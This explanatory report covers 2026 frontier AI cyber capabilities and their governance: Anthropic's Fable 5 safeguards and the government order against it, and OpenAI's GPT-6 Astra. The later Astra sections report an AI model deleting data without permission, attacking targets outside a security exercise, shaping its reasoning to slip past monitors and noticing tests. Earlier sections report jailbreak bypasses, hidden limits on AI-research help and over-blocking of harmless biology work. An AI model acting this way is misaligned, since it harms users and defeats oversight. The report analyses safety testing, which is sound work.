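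He was right about GPT-5.5, but a model that needs expert guidance helps a novice less. His objection is also about finding flaws, and Anthropic was more worried about exploits. Anthropic had little choice but to keep the details secret while the flaws were unfixed. It published digital fingerprints of its reports so that it could later prove it already had them, but these don't show that the flaws were serious. The fixes are better evidence of that. OpenAI faced similar suspicions over GPT-2 in 2019 and had nothing as concrete to show.

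Independent tests partly support both sides. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a clear step up from earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. In May AISI added that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the previous trend. But Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, noted that AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The test network had no active defences, so the results provide little evidence of how a major bank would fare.

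Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They argued that withholding Mythos Preview looked excessive if GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking and already on sale. This is a fair challenge to withholding the model after April, although its strength depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### Whether attackers used the flaws

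At the end of July, VulnCheck announced that attackers had exploited only 1.3 percent of the flaws found with AI. In its summary, Garrity (2026) called this "a strong signal" that AI discovery had not yet led to a wave of AI-driven attacks. Garrity's original study, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), is more cautious.

Garrity combined his own list of published flaws credited to Anthropic with a Berkeley research group's list of AI-assisted discoveries, which gave him 1,061 flaws. He looked them up in VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The catalogue draws on dozens of sources, including decoy computers that VulnCheck runs to attract attacks. He found 14 matches, in products including Windows and the Linux kernel, according to VulnCheck's full report, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Only one of the 126 published flaws he traced to Glasswing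 was among them. It affected Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and let a stranger read a site's database.

Garrity compared the 1.3 percent with a general rate of 1.4 percent for the first half of 2026 and concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others. The comparison is rough because he calculated the general rate by dividing all flaws newly known to be exploited, including old ones, by the number of flaws published in the same six months. About three in ten of those exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. Most AI-found flaws are probably newer than that, so attackers have had less time to use them. Compared only with flaws of the same age, they might be exploited somewhat more often than average.

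The study also provides little evidence about the danger Anthropic described, because it tracks flaws that researchers found and published, and an attacker who finds a zero-day with AI has good reason to keep it secret. It can't count the thousands of flaws Anthropic had found but not yet disclosed, either.

Garrity judged the alarm "overhyped" on the evidence so far, but called the impact "real but modest" and the risk not imaginary. The low count is evidence against an immediate wave of attacks on newly published flaws, but much weaker evidence that Glasswing prevented one. Repairs cannot explain why there were few attacks on open-source software, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported there were still unfixed. They may have done more to protect browsers and operating systems, whose makers fixed flaws quickly. Keeping the model from attackers may also have helped, at least until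 they could get a similar one.

Many attackers may not have needed new flaws. A third of the flaws newly known to be exploited were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plug-ins, and criminals can often get in through a known flaw that the site's owner has not fixed. The study's data end in June, when the best downloadable models were still well behind Mythos Preview at building browser attacks. If exploitation rose after downloadable models caught up, that would suggest that withholding Mythos Preview had given defenders useful time.

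## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: released, withdrawn by government order and restored

On 9 June 2026, two months after deciding to keep Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions. Anyone could buy access to Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against dangerous uses. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the safeguards on hacking, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Three days after the release, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off both versions worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

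### Why Anthropic released it

In April Anthropic had said it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards were now strong enough. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. Only a week before the launch, however, it had written that no developer it knew of had good enough safeguards.

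Anthropic also cited the model's potential benefits. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The drug-design result is a better argument for restricted access than for public release, because Fable 5 blocked most biology requests.

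Anthropic chose to block too much at first so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A delay would also have cost money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted. Withholding the model would have protected people less than it had in April, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on sale.

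### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user is told. An honest user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets a fairly good answer. False alarms therefore do less harm than they would if the request were refused, so Anthropic can use stricter classifiers.

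Anthropic made the classifiers strict on purpose. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building an attack from several software flaws, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws in a program. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past a classifier reaches only harmless material.

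For biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic worried that well-funded groups would seek help with dangerous research, and that the model had become good enough to give it. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the way a virus used in gene therapy assembles its shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

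At launch Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, without telling users when it did so. The next day, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic apologised and switched to the same visible fallback it used for other subjects, though he wished it had dropped the restriction altogether. A hidden limit gives less information to someone probing the safeguards, but it also leaves an honest researcher unable to tell whether a poor answer shows the model's real ability.

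Strict classifiers produce many false alarms when few sessions are malicious. Suppose 100 of a model's 10 million sessions are malicious, and the classifiers catch 99 percent of those and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. They would catch 99 malicious sessions and wrongly flag about 500,000 others.

| | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 499,995 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,499,905 |
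| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one in 5,000 flagged requests is then malicious. The company can reasonably send all flagged requests to a weaker model, but it can't ban or report half a million people to stop 99 attackers. To find the attackers, it has to look for other signs, such as an account that keeps trying. Anthropic therefore began keeping all business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests.

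A better classifier that wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless sessions instead of 5 percent would interrupt about 450,000 fewer of them, and about one flag in 500 would be for a malicious session. But the one malicious session that gets through might still do more harm than all the interruptions, especially if the attacker can repeat the method.

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of real sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. A novelist might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one on almost every question.

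### How well the safeguards held up in tests

Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders for faults they found. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One of Anthropic's outside partners asked Fable 5 directly for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

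A criminal group could spend much longer than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at random, at an average of one every T hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000/T), which is 37 percent when T is 1,000. So the result is quite compatible with a jailbreak that takes about 1,000 hours to find, and ten people working full time would put in that many hours in two and a half weeks. The test is strong evidence against jailbreaks that are much easier to find, because if the average were 200 hours, the chance of finding none would be less than one percent.

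Anthropic said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them so slow and costly to find that it could detect attackers before they did much damage. Detecting them in time depends on Anthropic's monitoring, which a bug bounty hardly tests.

### The order of 12 June

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models |
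| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | The department lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and the government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had reasons not to raise a false alarm, although it also makes its own models.

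Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, but what happened next is disputed. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

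At 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) had a program send the model a greeting about once a minute to record when his access ended. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

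### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a way he linked to the working of "a cyber weapon". By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company put its product ahead of safety. Officials told Fox Business that bypassing the safeguards had opened up the full hacking abilities of the restricted version.

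In his letter, Lutnick expressed a more specific fear, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official also told Axios that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic had used the same argument, that defenders need a head start, to justify withholding Mythos Preview. It had also warned for two months about what such a model could do, so it had little reason to be surprised that officials took a reported bypass seriously.

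Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing new. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin.

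Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It said that all safeguards in the industry have narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling a model over one would stop nearly all new releases if the government treated every company alike. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

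If Anthropic's comparison is right, the bypass gave no uplift on the tasks in Amazon's report. The two sides disagree about what else the same method might have unlocked, which the comparison doesn't show. Later events favour Anthropic. The government lifted the controls after the company blocked the one technique in the report, which suggests that officials no longer thought the safeguards were generally broken. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. But that is Anthropic's summary of their view, and the government has published no evidence of its own.

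Many people suspected that politics was involved. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the export order as proof that he had been right. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Two weeks later officials also delayed an OpenAI model, so they were probably worried about more than one company. But they made only a request to OpenAI, before its launch, whereas they issued Anthropic an order after its model was already out and threatened criminal penalties.

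Officials described a risk but no actual damage, and Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result. However, the model had been public for only three days, too short a time to learn much from the absence of attacks.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, citing significant progress in the talks (Fortune, 2026). These partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list of users at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. They had lasted 18 days, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026)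 by the law firm Spencer Fane.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It admitted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained of these interruptions soon after Fable 5's return, and of blocked answers to basic biology questions. By Anthropic's own account, then, the classifier disrupted its customers' harmless work to block something that any of its recent models could do. The company may still have thought this worthwhile to get the model back.

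Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It would quickly tell them about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
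- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

The promise of early access is the most useful of these for preventing another dispute, because a fault found before launch can be fixed without cutting anyone off. Early access would not have been enough in June, if it is true that the government had already tested and approved Fable 5. Both sides also needed a way to decide how serious a newly found fault was.

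### A scale for jailbreaks

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks on four criteria. It said it was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak gives abilities that greatly speed up even experts |
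| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

The capability and breadth scores measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem. Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also planned to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. According to ThreatCluster, a site that collects security news, the company published a fuller version of the scale on 2 July.

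The June post did not explain how to combine the scores, and the method can change which jailbreak ranks as worse. If each criterion runs from 0 to 3, a well-known trick that works instantly on everything but gives access only to what weaker models already offer might score 0, 3, 3 and 3, a total of 9. A difficult, little-known method that unlocks expert-level attacks might score 3, 2, 1 and 1, a total of 7. Adding the scores therefore ranks the harmless trick as worse. Multiplying them gives 0 and 6, which is more sensible because a jailbreak with no capability gain adds no danger, however easy it is to use.

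The capability score measures uplift, so it has the shifting-baseline problem that Anthropic had avoided for biological weapons by using a fixed baseline. A shifting baseline makes more sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first than for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

The scale alone could not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic would have scored the Amazon bypass near zero for capability gain, while the officials who thought it gave access to the model's full abilities would have scored it high. But using the scale would have made clear to both sides that they needed to test whether the same method worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

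### Government review before release

The executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review system. Secret tests measure how good a model is at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out using this part of it to require a licence to release a model.

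Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic anyway, using a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The legal grounds were new because Fable 5's users abroad received only its answers, not the model itself. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in three published opinions that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had this power. Officials could point out that the law also covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that a model's answers might include instructions for a cyberattack.

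One of Anthropic's customers, which had staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking what facts supported the claimed military risk and whether the department had consulted other agencies (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required. He said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm (S&P Global (2026)).

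Under the voluntary system, two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked for such a restriction before a launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and on 26 June it gave access to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

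The government had some reason for caution. OpenAI reported that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of building exploits, although it did not produce a complete working attack on the browsers Chromium and Firefox by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the delay but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the public and from people defending computer systems. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The government then cleared a general release, set for 9 July according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The limited preview lasted 13 days.

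The system is formally voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies that do not follow the order's route know the government has "tools at our disposal". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a licensing system in all but name. The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published them by mid-October.

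Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could prepare its model to look less capable. Hiding which models the framework covers is harder to justify. Conner also asks whether developers may still share models with foreign governments, which matters because AISI had come closer than Anthropic's other outside testers to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

Anthropic accepts government control in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order used this kind of power with few of those protections. Its defenders can reply that Congress had not passed a law of the kind he proposed, and that officials who believe a dangerous tool is already in public use can't wait for one.

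### Looser safeguards in later versions

Anthropic had said at launch that it would narrow Fable 5's safeguards as it learned to separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. On 7 August it announced a new biology classifier that, in its tests, cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85 percent. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

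Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that users of its coding tool would see about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards. Part of the reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, though not to write exploits for them or test a system by trying to break in. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had mostly found flaws, so Anthropic was now permitting much of the behaviour that had led to the June order. The company reported no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe class for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

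Anthropic also relaxed its data retention rule, which had been unpopular with business customers. It planned to let them store the records on cloud systems they controlled and review suspicious use themselves. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no records kept. This was a concession, because the company had said it needed the records to notice new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It presumably trusts large, known customers more than anonymous ones, although a criminal could steal a known customer's login.

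Anthropic set up separate programmes for vetted professionals in cybersecurity and the life sciences, with fewer restrictions in the user's own field. It developed the life sciences programme with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 launched, it was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing with officials which foreign partners could have it.

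## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: released at OpenAI's highest risk level

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. It had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Neither the original framework nor the 2025 version ruled out releasing a model as capable as Astra, though the launch can appear to break OpenAI's December 2023 promise to release only models at "medium" risk or below. The 2025 version gave OpenAI more freedom to decide what was safe enough.

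### One rule in two versions

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI scored each model twice in each area of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. Each score was low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI (2023) said it would release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that score was high or below. It could therefore release a model with critical hacking abilities if safeguards reduced the risk to medium or below. OpenAI suggested that limiting a model to trusted customers might be one such safeguard.

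OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the score for risk remaining after safeguards and keeps only two capability levels, High and Critical. High means a model could make existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical means it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI judges safeguards separately, and they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

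| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Remaining risk is medium or below | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Remaining risk is high or below | A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development too |
| Exploits that make a model Critical | Zero-day exploits for all software, without human help | Zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems, without human help |
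| Final decision | OpenAI's leaders, whom the board can overrule | OpenAI's leaders, with oversight by a board committee |

OpenAI's leaders had the final say under both the 2023 and 2025 frameworks, but in 2023 they had to match the risk remaining after safeguards to a written description. In cybersecurity, for example, a model was medium risk if it could at least double an attacker's speed at important tasks, and high risk if it could build valuable exploits for well-defended targets by itself. To release Astra under those rules, OpenAI would have had to conclude that its safeguards kept users from getting that much help, and outsiders could have tested this claim. Under the 2025 framework, staff set a target for each safeguard, but the framework does not define how much remaining risk is acceptable overall.

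A good argument for separating the two judgements is that safeguards do not make a model less capable, and someone who finds a jailbreak may be able to use its full abilities. A single score for remaining risk can hide this. The revision also made the Critical level easier to reach, since a model no longer has to be able to attack all software.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule on development. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it applied the 2025 definition to Astra. By then it had described many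 new controls in blog posts and paused the work that did not meet them, while other work on Astra continued. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the Critical standard, but it had not published a standard that others could check them against.

Under the 2025 framework's clause about rivals, mentioned in the first section, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep OpenAI's safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra. However, its Safety Advisory Group already considers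 other companies' releases when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, so competition can affect a decision without the clause.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document applying parts of the framework to new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI first warned publicly on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The company moved Astra into more isolated test environments, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring the model whenever it worked as an agent. It also paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

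OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported further delays on 18 August, partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The company had been preparing safeguards for weeks, but outsiders had only two days to question its finding before the release.

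OpenAI gave some users access to more abilities than others. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing code to demonstrate an exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. This tiered access resembles Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

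### The evidence for the rating

A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either build zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not specify which of these abilities Astra had shown, but most of its evidence concerns exploits.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra managed to run code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and needed far less output to do it. It also found two zero-days along the way and used them in an exploit. (OpenAI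 ran this test with the access it planned for Daybreak Blue, so the standard version would do less.)

Experts also tested Astra against a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. It combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. GPT-5.6 Sol had not built a complete browser attack by itself.

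The published examples cover only a few products, but the definition refers to many systems. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and overrating the danger of a model this capable is safer than underrating it. OpenAI also thought that Astra had definitely crossed the threshold, whereas the biology ratings of 2025 were precautionary.

### The remaining 8.5 percent

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

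The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other AI models wrote the prompts for the fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were to be expected. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist some of the same automated attackers. To check that the training worked more generally, it took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

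The model's answers broke the rules in the remaining 8.5 percent of cases, so refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. But this is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed, because the prompts were unusually hard and the company tested the model without the classifiers and other protections it has in public use. An answer that breaks the rules may also give an attacker only a small part of what they need.

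Suppose each attempt has an 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, and a classifier catches 95 percent (an invented figure) of the answers that get through. If all these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success, refusals only | Chance of at least one success, with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 59% | 4% |
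| 100 | More than 99% | 35% |

If the two layers failed independently, an attacker would need about 235 attempts on average to get past both. But they may fail together, because a prompt that disguises an attack as routine maintenance might get past both the model and the classifier. As with the biology safeguards of 2025, the average refusal rate matters less than whether any single method works reliably and how quickly OpenAI finds it. Astra also did better than earlier models in OpenAI's tests against automated attackers that adapted to the model's answers, which counted a model as successful only if it withstood every attempt.

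### Astra acting without permission

OpenAI also worried that Astra might misuse its hacking abilities even without a malicious user. To estimate how often Astra would overstep its instructions, the company had it continue 54,218 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, using simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 tasks for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this improvement, a million similar tasks after public release would still produce about 630 serious flags at Astra's rate.

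AISI found more worrying behaviour when it gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so AISI could not tell whether the model would do the same in the real world.

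As another safeguard, OpenAI monitors the public version whenever it uses tools, partly by reading the reasoning the model writes before it acts. But Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes there. In one test, OpenAI told models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed the rules 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the right answer.

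OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a difficult task inside unrelated text. Monitors given both the model's reasoning and its actions caught much more than those given only its reasoning. Still, when OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, the model sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alarm.

OpenAI released Astra despite this because its tests showed that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found little misbehaviour in its own short evaluation but did not think this proved much. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, and monitoring its written reasoning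 is then less likely to reveal the difference. However, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol in the coding simulation after OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned being tested.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's formal reason for releasing Astra was that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It also wanted the benefits of AI to be "broadly accessible", and expected Astra to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later described a "defender's window", a short period in which AI could give defenders an advantage.

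Helping defenders is a better reason for restricted access than for public release, because the standard version of Astra refuses much of the work that security teams would want. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate defensive work. The case for public release therefore depends mainly on Astra's other uses, and on how well the safeguards block hacking without blocking those uses.

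Competition may also have mattered. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the company felt an urgent need to prepare for similar development elsewhere. That need is a good reason to strengthen defences, but it does not by itself require selling the model to everyone.

The tests before launch cannot show whether anyone has since used Astra to cause damage. If no attack were publicly attributed to Astra in its first three months, that would be only weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because attackers keep their zero-days secret. OpenAI had identified the danger by 2023, when its framework described a model that could build zero-day exploits without human help.

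### New controls and proposed limits

OpenAI continued to change its procedures after the release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September, proposed that developers document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power companies use. OpenAI described this as a long-term aim and was still writing a framework for it.

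OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, set out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if it detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. The 2025 framework had left the rules for developing Critical models unwritten, and these controls partly fill that gap.

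OpenAI also began to argue for limits that would apply to every leading developer. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki proposed using perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

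perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

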